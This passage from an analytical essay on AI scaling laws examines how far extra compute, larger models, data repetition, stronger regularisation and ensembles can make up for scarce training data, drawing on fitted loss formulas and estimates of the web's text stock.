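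The experiments also differed in quality. Kaplan and colleagues used the same training length and learning-rate schedule for all their models. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and it should shrink as a run nears its end. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule much too long for the run makes the final loss worse, so the 2020 results understate what shorter runs can achieve. Hoffmann and colleagues also used mostly larger models. So 0.74 is the better estimate for tokens trained, though Kaplan's lower figure still deserves some weight for a fixed dataset that a developer can reuse.

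The best evidence that σ is below 1 doesn't depend on which formula combines the inputs. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss of large models followed a power law in dataset size. By that law, a large model reaches a loss of about 4.0 with 22 million tokens and 2.1 with 23 billion. If model size and data were gross substitutes, a large enough model would do nearly as well with the small dataset as with the large one. The largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a far larger one might have done better, but nothing in the results suggests it.

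### Whether a larger model can replace missing data

The 2022 paper's first reply to the worry about scarce data relies on the additive form of Hoffmann's law. Model size and data appear in separate terms, so a developer who lacks data can lower the loss by training a larger model. The re-fitted law supports this for moderate shortages. The table shows what it would take to match Chinchilla's loss with fewer tokens if the model reads each token once.

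| Tokens trained | Model size needed | Compute, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1 |
| 700 billion | 170 billion | 1.2 |
| 350 billion | 1.04 trillion | 3.7 |
| 280 billion | 3.4 trillion | 9.6 |
| 188 billion or fewer | no size is enough | no amount is enough |

With half the data, a model must be 2.4 times as large to match Chinchilla's loss, but it processes half as many tokens, so compute rises by only about a fifth. With a fifth of the data, matching that loss takes almost ten times the compute. Below 188 billion tokens, the data term alone exceeds Chinchilla's reducible loss, so no model is large enough. The lower rows of the table are extrapolations, since the largest model used in the fit had 16 billion parameters.

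The data term also sets a floor on the loss when no data is missing. According to the re-fit, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, of which 0.075 comes from the data term. An infinitely large model trained on the same tokens would therefore still have about half of that loss.

σ alone doesn't determine how costly a shortage is. The original fit has a slightly higher σ, which ought to make replacement easier, yet it requires a model 3.8 times as large to make up for losing half of Chinchilla's data. It attributes more of the loss to data in the first place, so there is less to gain from a larger model.

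The reply can be made stronger. Because the parameter and data terms are separate, the absolute gain from a larger model doesn't depend on the amount of data. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters lowers the loss by 0.0175 whether the model trains on 1.4 trillion tokens or a hundredth as many. Scarce data therefore does not reduce the return to a given increase in size for someone who cares about absolute loss and spends extra compute only on parameters.

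Scarce data does reduce the percentage gain from more compute. Doubling compute removes 11% of the reducible loss with 1.4 trillion tokens, 7% with 140 billion, and less than 4% with 14 billion. The 2022 paper's growth forecast depends on this percentage gain, so scarce data is still a problem for the forecast even if the loss is additively separable.

Separability is also an assumption, not an experimental finding. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the formula by splitting the loss into three parts: the unpredictability of text, the limits of a network of a given size, and the shortfall from taking only a finite number of training steps on a finite sample. Theory suggests that the rate at which the third part shrinks needn't depend on the number of parameters, so they assumed that this part depends only on D. They reasoned about a model that sees each example once, so the assumption is least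 secure when examples are reused, as a field short of data would want to do.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) drops the assumption. Its law separates tokens trained from unique data, and in the notation used here the reducible part is

a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ

The last term grows with model size, because a larger model overfits a small dataset more. With a fixed stock of unique data, loss is therefore lowest at some finite model size, even if compute is unlimited. As the model approaches that size, the number of parameters needed to replace one more unit of data grows without limit, so σ between model size and unique data falls to zero. Under this law, the 2022 paper's reply fails well before a developer reaches the floor in Hoffmann's law.

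A simpler argument uses only the shape of Hoffmann's law. The combinations of model size and tokens that give the same loss form a curve that levels off in both directions, because reaching that loss takes a minimum amount of each input, however much of the other there is. Gross complements behave this way, and if the inputs are gross complements, cheaper compute on its own produces an overhang, a stock of computing power that developers can't fully use until they find more data.

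The argument is right about the law, but the curves level off because of the formula, so they aren't evidence for it. They also don't show that the inputs must be used in nearly fixed proportions. At 0.74, σ is much closer to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 than to zero, which is why so little extra compute makes up for losing half the data. People who make this argument sometimes use "complements" in its other sense, to mean inputs that raise each other's returns, but Hoffmann's law rules that out for absolute loss.

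### Vision models with data and training varied separately

Experiments that train a language model on each token only once can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in computer vision. Thompson, a co-author of the 2022 paper, also worked on this one. The team needed a production function for accuracy to work out whether it is most profitable for a firm to automate a visual task fully, partly or not at all.

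The researchers started with a Swin Transformer, an image-recognition network, which they had trained on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to tell apart 2, 10, 100 or all 500 of the remaining classes. For each of these four tasks they used five amounts of data, from 13 to 1,300 images per class, and four model sizes, from 7,300 parameters to 87.8 million. That makes 80 settings, with 50 observations of each. The paper describes the 50 as replications but labels them with its symbol for training steps, so they may be readings taken at different points in training.

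The fitted law is the sum of a constant and three terms, one each for data, training steps and model size. Its coefficients change with the number of classes. Li and colleagues rejected a CES model because it would force σ to be the same everywhere. They acknowledge that their own formula automatically keeps every σ between 0 and 1. They also remark that computer scientists seem to assume, without saying so, that inputs are complementary. The law explained 96% of the variation in the 20% of observations they held out for testing.

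The exponent on data is 0.02 for a task with two classes, 0.32 for 100 and 0.50 for 1,000. Over the same range, the exponent on steps rises from 0.40 to 0.52 and the exponent on model size falls from 0.59 to 0.33. From these exponents, Li and colleagues calculate σ for each pair of inputs at a baseline of 100,000 images, a million steps and 5 million parameters. They conclude that in simple tasks σ between data and either steps or model size is 0.98, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, and that the inputs become stronger complements as tasks get harder.

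The published values don't follow from the fitted law under the usual definition of σ. Each formula in the paper's appendix is a weighted average of 1 plus one exponent and 1 plus another, so it always gives more than 1 when the exponents are positive. For data and steps in the two-class task, the formula gives 1.02, but the published table has the reciprocal, 0.98, so the formulas appear to be for 1/σ. They also contain positive powers of the inputs where the fitted law leads to negative ones, and taking the reciprocal doesn't correct that. The next table compares the published values with those from the standard formula, using the same coefficients and baseline.

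| Number of classes | σ, data and steps: published | recomputed | σ, data and model size: published | recomputed | σ, steps and model size: published | recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.885 | 0.982 | 0.751 | 0.716 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 0.758 | 0.745 | 0.758 | 0.740 | 0.694 | 0.695 |
| 1,000 | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.749 | 0.722 |

All the recomputed values are below 1, and for harder tasks they are close to the published ones. The main change is in the two-class task, where σ between data and model size drops from 0.98 to 0.75. At that value, a larger model substitutes for data about as poorly in the two-class task as in one with 100 classes. Between data and steps, σ still falls as tasks get harder, as in the published values, but it starts lower.

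Two details of the calculation could change these numbers. The fitted equation uses images per class, while the published values appear to use the total. Dividing the 100,000 images by the number of classes changes the recomputed values by about 0.05 at most. The paper also calls its figures Allen–Uzawa elasticities, which let the third input adjust too. Under that definition, the two-class values would be 0.92, 0.81 and 0.59, which don't match the published ones either. The text describes holding the third input at its baseline, which fits the standard two-input definition.

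These estimates are the most relevant for a field short of data, because data here means distinct images, and steps and model size are the two ways of using more compute on them. But the two-class figures are a large extrapolation, from runs with at most 2,600 images to a baseline of 100,000. With an exponent of 0.02, doubling the number of images shrinks the data term by only about 1%. The relatively high σ between data and steps in that task comes largely from this tiny exponent. It reflects how little extra images improved an already trained network, and it isn't evidence that longer training can replace images a network needs.

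## Testing which input is the limiting one

The best-measured values of σ are for data and model size. A developer who is short of data, however, starts with a compute budget (C) and a stock of unique data (U), and how they use the budget on that data determines the model's size. To find out whether scarce data lowers the return to compute, we need to restate the scaling law in terms of C and U.

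### Why model size is not compute

Because C = 6ND, a developer who processes more tokens with the same compute must train a smaller model. Suppose two developers each have 10²⁴ operations and train on their data once. The one with 1 trillion unique tokens can train a model with 167 billion parameters, while the one with 100 billion can train a model ten times as large.

If both developers double their compute and use the increase entirely for more parameters, the re-fitted law of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts that the loss falls by 0.0129 for the developer with more data and by 0.0058 for the developer with less data. That developer gains less because their model is already so large that doubling it helps little.

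This weakens the 2022 paper's first reply. Under Hoffmann's law, the absolute gain from a given increase in model size doesn't depend on the amount of data, but the absolute gain from extra compute does. With a single pass over the data, cutting the data tenfold lowers the gain from extra compute by 55%.

### Comparing the optimum with the stock

The test has two steps. Calculate how many tokens a compute-optimal run would process with the available budget, then compare that number with the unique data available. Hoffmann and colleagues give a closed form for the optimum:

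D* = (βB/αA)^(1/(α + β)) × (C/6)^(α/(α + β))

With the re-fitted coefficients, D* is about 8.36 × (C/6)^0.487. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a simpler formula, D* = √(20C/6), and almost the same answer. For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, the first formula gives 1.74 trillion tokens and the second gives 1.83 trillion.

If U is larger than D*, compute is the limiting input. Extra data of the same quality doesn't help at that budget, because training on it would require a smaller model, which would raise the loss more than the extra tokens would lower it. Better data can still help, and a developer with more text than they can train on can select the best of it. If U is smaller than D*, the developer is data-limited.

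The rule also gives the compute budget at which a stock of U tokens becomes the limiting input, C = 0.3U². That is 3 × 10²¹ operations for 100 billion tokens and 3 × 10²³ for 1 trillion. Because U is squared, doubling the data quadruples the compute budget it can support.

The result depends heavily on how fast D* grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended 1.8 times as many tokens for each tenfold increase in compute, while the 20-token rule implies 3.2 times as many. Over a thousandfold increase, the data requirement grows about 6 times under the first rule and 32 times under the second, so a developer could have enough data under the first but be data-limited under the second.

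The evidence favours the second rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and found that its guidance still held. It also describes two later explanations for the older result. One attributes it to the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that should have changed with scale. The other attributes much of it to leaving out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process.

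However, the best ratio isn't always 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study that found that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. For the same reason, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) searched for the best model size separately for each method and budget, with both scarce and plentiful data. A field such as protein structure would need its own ratio.

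Developers may also want more data than D*. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* points out that deployed models rarely have the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, because a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run once it has users. A developer can therefore run short of data for the model they want to sell without being data-limited in the sense used here. However, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of more data in extremely long runs.

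### The elasticity between compute and unique data

Suppose a data-limited developer reads everything once. Model size is then C/(6U), and Hoffmann's law becomes

L = E + A(6U/C)^α + B/U^β

As compute grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches a floor of E + B/U^β.

If X is the size term and Y is the data term, one per cent more compute reduces X by α%, which lowers the loss by αX/100. One per cent more data reduces Y by β%, but processing the extra data leaves less compute for model size, which increases X by α%. The net gain from data is therefore (βY − αX)/100. This gain is positive whenever U is below D* and zero at D*, so checking its sign is equivalent to the earlier test.

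Let r be the ratio of the gain from 1% more compute to the gain from 1% more data:

r = αX / (βY − αX)

The rate of exchange between compute and data is (C/U)/r. To find σ, raise the ratio of compute to data by 1% while keeping the loss constant. Compute then rises by 1/(1 + r)% and data falls by r/(1 + r)%. X depends only on the ratio of compute to data, so it falls by α%, while Y rises by βr/(1 + r)%. Putting these changes into the definition of r shows that r falls by α + r(α + β) per cent. The rate of exchange therefore rises by 1 + α + r(α + β) per cent, and

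σ = 1 / [1 + α + r(α + β)]

Since r can't be negative for a data-limited developer, σ never exceeds 1/(1 + α), or 0.74 with the re-fitted coefficients. For a developer who trains on the data once, compute and unique data are always gross complements. The additive form of the law guarantees this, as it does for model size and tokens.

The share U/D* measures how scarce the data is. With the re-fitted coefficients, this share alone determines r, σ and the percentage gain from compute.

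| Unique data as a share of D* | r (gain from compute ÷ gain from data) | σ between compute and unique data | Fall in reducible loss from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0.18% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.14% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.01% |

The second row describes a developer who fails the test but still gains more from 1% more compute than from 1% more data. The two gains are equal when the developer has about 38% of the compute-optimal tokens. Being data-limited is therefore a matter of degree, and a mild shortage of data lowers the return to compute only a little.

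σ rises as data gets scarcer. Near D*, an extra token is almost worthless, so losing a few tokens multiplies the value of the next one. This is a large percentage change in the rate of exchange, which means a low σ. Far below D*, each token is already valuable and its value changes more gradually, so σ is higher. The return to compute still falls as data gets scarcer, because compute can reduce only the size term, which becomes a small share of the total loss.

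A CES model therefore can't describe the whole range, because it assumes a constant σ. With σ set to about 0.7, it would be a fair local approximation for a developer with a tenth of the optimal data or less, but a poor one for a developer who has just begun to run short of data.

### A tenfold increase in compute

The next table applies the re-fitted law to a developer who raises compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations. With unlimited data, the developer follows the compute-optimal split and goes from 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens to 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens. In the rows with limited data, the developer trains on all the unique data once and uses the extra compute for a larger model.

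| Unique data | Reducible loss at 10²⁴ | Reducible loss at 10²⁵ | Fall | Lowest possible with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.143 | 0.095 | 34% | 0 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.145 | 0.112 | 23% | 0.085 |
| 100 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.210 | 7% | 0.197 |

At 10²⁴ operations, the developer with 1 trillion tokens is hardly worse off than one with unlimited data, but it gains about a third less from the next tenfold increase in compute. A field can therefore have good results today and still be close to the point where more compute helps much less.

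With 100 billion tokens, a run of 10²⁴ operations performs only as well as a run of 8 × 10²² operations with plenty of data. Raising compute tenfold from there helps as much as raising it by about 47% would if data were plentiful. Even unlimited compute would only match a run of 1.6 × 10²³ operations with unlimited data, which is 56 times the budget at which the 100 billion tokens start to limit performance. Under this law, the factor of 56 is the same for any amount of data.

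The 7% is less reliable than the 23%. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. The developer with 100 billion tokens has 0.06 tokens per parameter at the smaller budget and 0.006 at the larger one, far below the range where the formula fits. If those five runs are a guide, a single pass with such a large model would do worse than the table suggests. The developer with 1 trillion tokens goes from 6 tokens per parameter to 0.6, which is still above 0.4, although the models would be far larger than any used in the fit.

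The contrast holds with Hoffmann's original coefficients as well as with the re-fit. Without the rounding in the published text, the original coefficients give a fall of 30% with unlimited data and 5% with 100 billion tokens.

### Datasets too small for the power law

With very few training examples, adding more may not improve a model, even though scaling laws imply that every extra example helps a little. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet with 1 to 800 images for each of its 1,000 classes. Below roughly 25 images per class, the classifiers did about as well as random guessing, which gets 99.9% of images wrong. Above that, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data.

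*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) describes a learning curve with three regions. In the small-data region, a model can only guess. In the power-law region, each new example improves predictions by a predictable amount. In the last region, the error levels off at a minimum set by mislabelled examples and the randomness of the task itself. The paper reports power-law regions in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and it places most existing large-scale applications in the power-law region.

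In the small-data region, neither a larger network nor a few more examples helps, so both returns are close to zero and r is meaningless. A CES model can't reproduce this, because it gives both inputs a positive marginal product everywhere. Hoffmann's law also fails there, because its data term grows without limit as the dataset shrinks, whereas a model that gives each of 1,000 classes an equal chance has a loss of only 6.9. Neither formula applies to a field with only a handful of examples.

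The threshold of 25 images isn't universal. Hestness and colleagues warn that badly chosen training settings can keep a model at chance accuracy even when it has enough data to learn. They also trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and helps prevent overfitting. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that when data was scarce, the language models that were largest relative to their data needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. A better-tuned classifier might therefore have started learning with fewer images. So might one already trained on other images, like the network that Li and colleagues fine-tuned with as few as 13 images per class.

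Hestness and colleagues' method is also useful in a field that has no fitted scaling law. They trained models on subsets of the data, each about twice the size of the last, and watched where the error stopped falling. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A network with 87 million parameters stayed near the power-law trend for longer. When a small network levels off and a larger one keeps improving on the same recordings, the small network is limited by its size. If the larger one does no better, the researcher has probably run short of data or tuned the network badly.

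A researcher could compare compute with data directly by training at two compute budgets on two amounts of data, using the best model size for each of the four combinations. Dividing the gain from more compute by the gain from the same percentage increase in data estimates r without assuming a formula for the loss.

### The stock of text and its use by 2026

The best-known estimate of how much text is available has already changed a lot. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would have used all high-quality text by 2024. In a 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues moved the median date to 2028. They multiplied their estimate of good text by five because new results had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than curated sources such as books and scientific papers. They multiplied it by another two to five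 to allow for repeated use.

The revised estimate is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The researchers expect, with 80% confidence, that developers will be using all of these tokens at some point between 2026 and 2032. They calculate that this much data could support a compute-optimal training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

The 300 trillion isn't U, because it includes an allowance for repeating data. We can get closer to U by starting from the raw stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web pages indexed by search engines hold 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues believe 10% to 40% of web text, after removal of duplicates, is good enough to train on. That leaves very roughly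 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web and 13 to 52 trillion in Common Crawl.

For a single pass, these stocks would start to bind at the following budgets.

| Source of text | Usable unique tokens | Budget at which data starts to bind |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 13 to 52 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Indexed web | 50 to 200 trillion | 8 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁸ |

These budgets are well below 5 × 10²⁸, mainly because the budget depends on the square of the stock. Counting repetition as a threefold to fivefold increase in the stock raises the budget 9 to 25 times, so the forecast depends heavily on how well repeated text substitutes for new text.

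Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a more reliable test because their developers often publish token counts. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens. Training the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the compute-optimal amount of data for that budget is 4.6 trillion tokens. Meta had over three times that much, so it was not data-limited. It used the surplus to train a smaller model for longer, at roughly ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. With 15 trillion tokens, data would become the limiting input at about 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

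It is harder to tell which input limited the largest closed models, because OpenAI and Google didn't report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that each used around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies about 13 trillion tokens if the developers used the compute-optimal split. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training (the initial training on a large body of text) if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of hundredfold increases. OpenAI instead used less pre-training compute than it had for the previous model. A compute-optimal run of 10²⁷ operations would process about 58 trillion tokens, which is more than Common Crawl could supply and close to the low estimate for the indexed web.

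Language modelling thus seems to be near the point where data becomes the limiting input, and compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. When compute quadruples, the optimal number of tokens, D*, doubles, so the stock of text as a share of D* would roughly halve every year. At that pace, a developer with four times the necessary text would become data-limited in about two years. The pace may not last, as the GPT-5 case shows.

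Researchers and developers disagree about how much a shortage of data will limit scaling. Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data "the true limiting factor" in the long run, and lists medical text, mathematics, high-quality code and languages other than English as acutely scarce. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) claims that the largest training runs are close to using up high-quality web text. Epoch AI, however, examined compute, electricity and data in a report for Google DeepMind and concluded that the obstacles to scaling until 2030 can probably be overcome. Both sides could be right about different kinds of text, because one subject can be short of text even when the web as a whole is not.

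*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* reports a small experiment with scarce data. The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens each, but allowed only 10 billion tokens of original text, about an eighth of the 80 billion that would be compute-optimal for the budget. The ordinary model, which repeated the text, levelled off or improved slowly as it used up new tokens. The other model, whose text included added explanations, kept improving with the same number of training tokens. Compute therefore did not limit the ordinary model, though the result comes from a dataset more than a thousand times smaller than Llama 3's.

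Spending is another, weaker indicator of which input is limiting. A developer who minimises costs would spend on compute and data in the ratio r, so heavy spending on data would suggest a shortage. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became a bottleneck. But low spending on data is compatible with a shortage, because much web text costs little to collect and a developer can't buy more public text than people have written.

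### The rise in capability scores to September 2026

If data had become the limiting input and nothing else had changed, progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. This is good evidence against the claim that a shortage of text has already stopped progress.

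The faster trend provides little evidence about the return to compute with data held fixed, because developers changed their methods at the same time. It began with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models not trained to do this gained only 6 points a year. Compute also grew, with the processing power of AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can also add data that counts of public web text leave out, such as text generated by other models.

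The same rise in scores could therefore come from plentiful data and a steady return to compute, or from a falling return to pre-training compute that new methods and data more than offset. The GPT-5 case fits the second explanation, since OpenAI cut pre-training compute while the frontier kept advancing, but a company might also make that cut because other uses of compute had become more profitable. We can't tell from the index which explanation is right, because its scores come from finished models that differ in compute, data and training methods.

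## How much missing data extra compute can replace

Most of the calculations so far assumed that a developer trains on each piece of data once. A developer with spare compute can also repeat the data, train several models on it and average their predictions, switch to a different training objective, generate more text with a model, or train a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Repetition, averaging and new objectives increase a dataset's effective size by a limited factor. Generated text and checkable problems can increase it more, but only when another model or the checking program supplies information that the dataset doesn't contain.

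### Repeating the data

The standard estimate of what repeated data is worth comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs, or passes over the dataset. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. One saw only fresh text, while the other went through 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss on held-out text only 0.5% higher. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, scores hardly changed up to about four epochs and then began to drop.

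To summarise results like these, they calculate the effective data, D′, which is the amount of fresh data that would be worth as much as the repeated data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data and R is the number of extra passes over it, so R is 0 for a single epoch and 3 for four. The formula assumes that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. R*, fitted at 15.39, sets how fast the value decays. After R extra passes, the next repeated token is worth e^(−R/R*) of a fresh one.

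For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the formula gives these values.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data | Value of the next repeated token, relative to a fresh one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 94% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 82% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 8% |
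| no limit | no limit | 1.64 trillion | 0% |

The ceiling is 1 + R*, or 16.39, times the unique data. For 100 billion unique tokens, that is 1.64 trillion tokens, slightly less than the 1.74 trillion a compute-optimal run of 10²⁴ operations would use.

The law also limits how much a larger model can help, and this second ceiling matters more for the return to compute. Muennighoff and colleagues apply the same kind of decay to model size, because a huge model can't learn much more from a small dataset than a fairly large one can. The decay starts at the compute-optimal size for one pass over the data, about 5.1 billion parameters for 100 billion tokens, and its constant is 5.31. The model's effective size therefore never exceeds 6.31 times the compute-optimal size, or about 32 billion parameters.

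The fitted values of the two decay constants depend on each other. When the researchers let only repeated tokens lose value, R* fell to 2.9, which lowers the ceiling on effective data from 16.4 to 3.9 times the unique data. That version explains 74% of the variation in their runs, and the full version with both constants explains 78%, so the evidence favours the full version only slightly.

The next table continues the earlier example of a developer who has 100 billion unique tokens and raises compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations. It uses the coefficients that Muennighoff and colleagues adopted for web text, and the developer chooses the best mix of model size and epochs at each budget.

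| Assumption | Reducible loss at 10²⁴ | Reducible loss at 10²⁵ | Fall | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited fresh data | 0.142 | 0.094 | 33% | 0 |
| One epoch, extra parameters keep their value | 0.222 | 0.208 | 6% | 0.196 |
| Repeats allowed, only repeated tokens lose value | 0.176 | 0.148 | 16% | 0.121 |
| Repeats allowed, extra parameters lose value too | 0.185 | 0.176 | 5% | 0.176 |

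At 10²⁴ operations, repeating data makes up for roughly half of the shortage, but it does less to preserve the return to further compute. In the version where only repeated tokens lose value, a tenfold increase in compute removes 16% of the reducible loss, about half of what it would remove with unlimited data. In the full version it removes 5%, which brings the developer to the floor. These percentages are rough because both versions involve models with far more than the 9 billion parameters that the researchers tested.

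The first repeats of a tiny dataset can be very valuable. With 100 million tokens, roughly the amount of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian web text left after filtering, the best model used 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the optimum for one pass. Training it took about 7,000 times as much compute, and its loss was less than half as high.

### Why a multiplier only delays the ceiling

A method that makes every unit of data k times as effective replaces D with kD in the CES model. If data and compute are gross complements, this makes the performance ceiling k^ν times as high, but more compute still can't raise performance past it. A method that raises σ, the elasticity of substitution between data and compute, removes the ceiling once σ reaches 1.

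The table uses the earlier example, with 10 units of data, equal weights and constant returns to scale. It compares a method that makes the data five times as effective with one that raises σ from 0.5 to 1.

| Units of compute | Performance at σ = 0.5 | Data five times as effective, σ = 0.5 | Data unchanged, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.2 | 66.7 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 95.2 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 99.5 | 316 |

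At 100 units of compute, the multiplier is the better of the two. It raises the compute elasticity from 0.09 to 0.33, so extra compute improves performance more for a while. By 1,000 units, the elasticity has fallen to 0.05 and performance is close to the new ceiling of 100. If σ is 1, the elasticity stays at 0.50 however much compute the developer adds.

Repetition is a slightly different case, because its multiplier grows with compute until it reaches a limit. Under this law, repetition lowers the loss but doesn't raise σ between compute and unique data, although in principle it could. In the version where only tokens lose value, σ for the developer with 100 billion tokens and 10²⁴ operations is 0.69 with one pass and 0.65 with repeats, and it never rises much above 0.74 at any budget.

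We can also express a multiplier as a delay. If the stock of text keeps roughly halving each year relative to the compute-optimal amount, making data five times as effective postpones a shortage by about two and a half years. Repetition can make data at most 16 times as effective, which would postpone it by only about four years.

### When extra passes raise the loss

The 2023 formula can't describe overfitting, because it assumes that another pass over the data never makes the model worse. In the experiments, extra passes sometimes did make it worse, and Muennighoff and colleagues left most of those runs out of the fit. In the journal version of the paper, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) suggest that poor training settings caused the damage. They expect that with the right regularisation, excess parameters would stop helping but wouldn't hurt.

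*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* puts the harm into the formula. Repeated tokens count in full towards lowering the loss, but they also incur an overfitting penalty. The simplest version of the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of unique data. The law therefore recommends larger models and fewer epochs than the 2023 law. The researchers tested this advice with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The new law called for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and the old one for 950 million parameters and seven epochs. The larger model finished with a loss about 0.09 lower.

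Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats by comparing each repeated run with models of the same size trained only on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of all the repeats fell to half that of a fresh token after about five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. In roughly a quarter of the runs where they could make the comparison, the extra compute raised the final loss above that of a single epoch on the same data.

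They also estimate when more compute stops helping. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss comes from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. That run takes 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 35 times the budget at which 500 million tokens start to limit single-pass training. With a billion tokens, the ratio is about 33. If this ratio held at 100 billion tokens, compute would stop helping at around 10²³ operations, and a developer with a budget of 10²⁴ should leave about nine tenths of it unused. But that extrapolates to a hundred times more data, from models with at most 361 million parameters.

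Other estimates of this stopping point are much higher. The best model Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens used about 7,000 times the one-pass budget. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout and tried up to 16 epochs, so their factor of 35 reflects that recipe more than the data.

The loss also depends on the order of the repeats, which a formula in N, U and R can't account for. Chai and Xiong compared runs with the same model size, unique data and number of epochs. Repeating one portion of the dataset several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (a measure of loss per unit of text).

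### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation is any technique that discourages a model from memorising its training examples. The most common one in language models is weight decay, which developers usually set to 0.1, a value inherited from training with plentiful data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, raising weight decay to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

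*Pre-training under infinite compute* studies how low the loss can go on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. Researchers at Stanford University trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary weight decay, the lowest loss they could reach was about 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs separately for each model size, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve approaches 3.43 as model size goes to infinity.

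Ensembles did better still. To make an ensemble, a developer trains several models separately on the same data, each with its own random starting point and data order, and averages their predictions. One theory is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the data. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. The estimated limit is 3.17 as both the number of models and their size go to infinity.

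The researchers express these losses as amounts of data by estimating how much text the ordinary recipe would need to match them. The limit for a single well-regularised model corresponds to 2.29 times as much data, and the limit for ensembles corresponds to 5.17 times as much. Without any extrapolation, the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much data.

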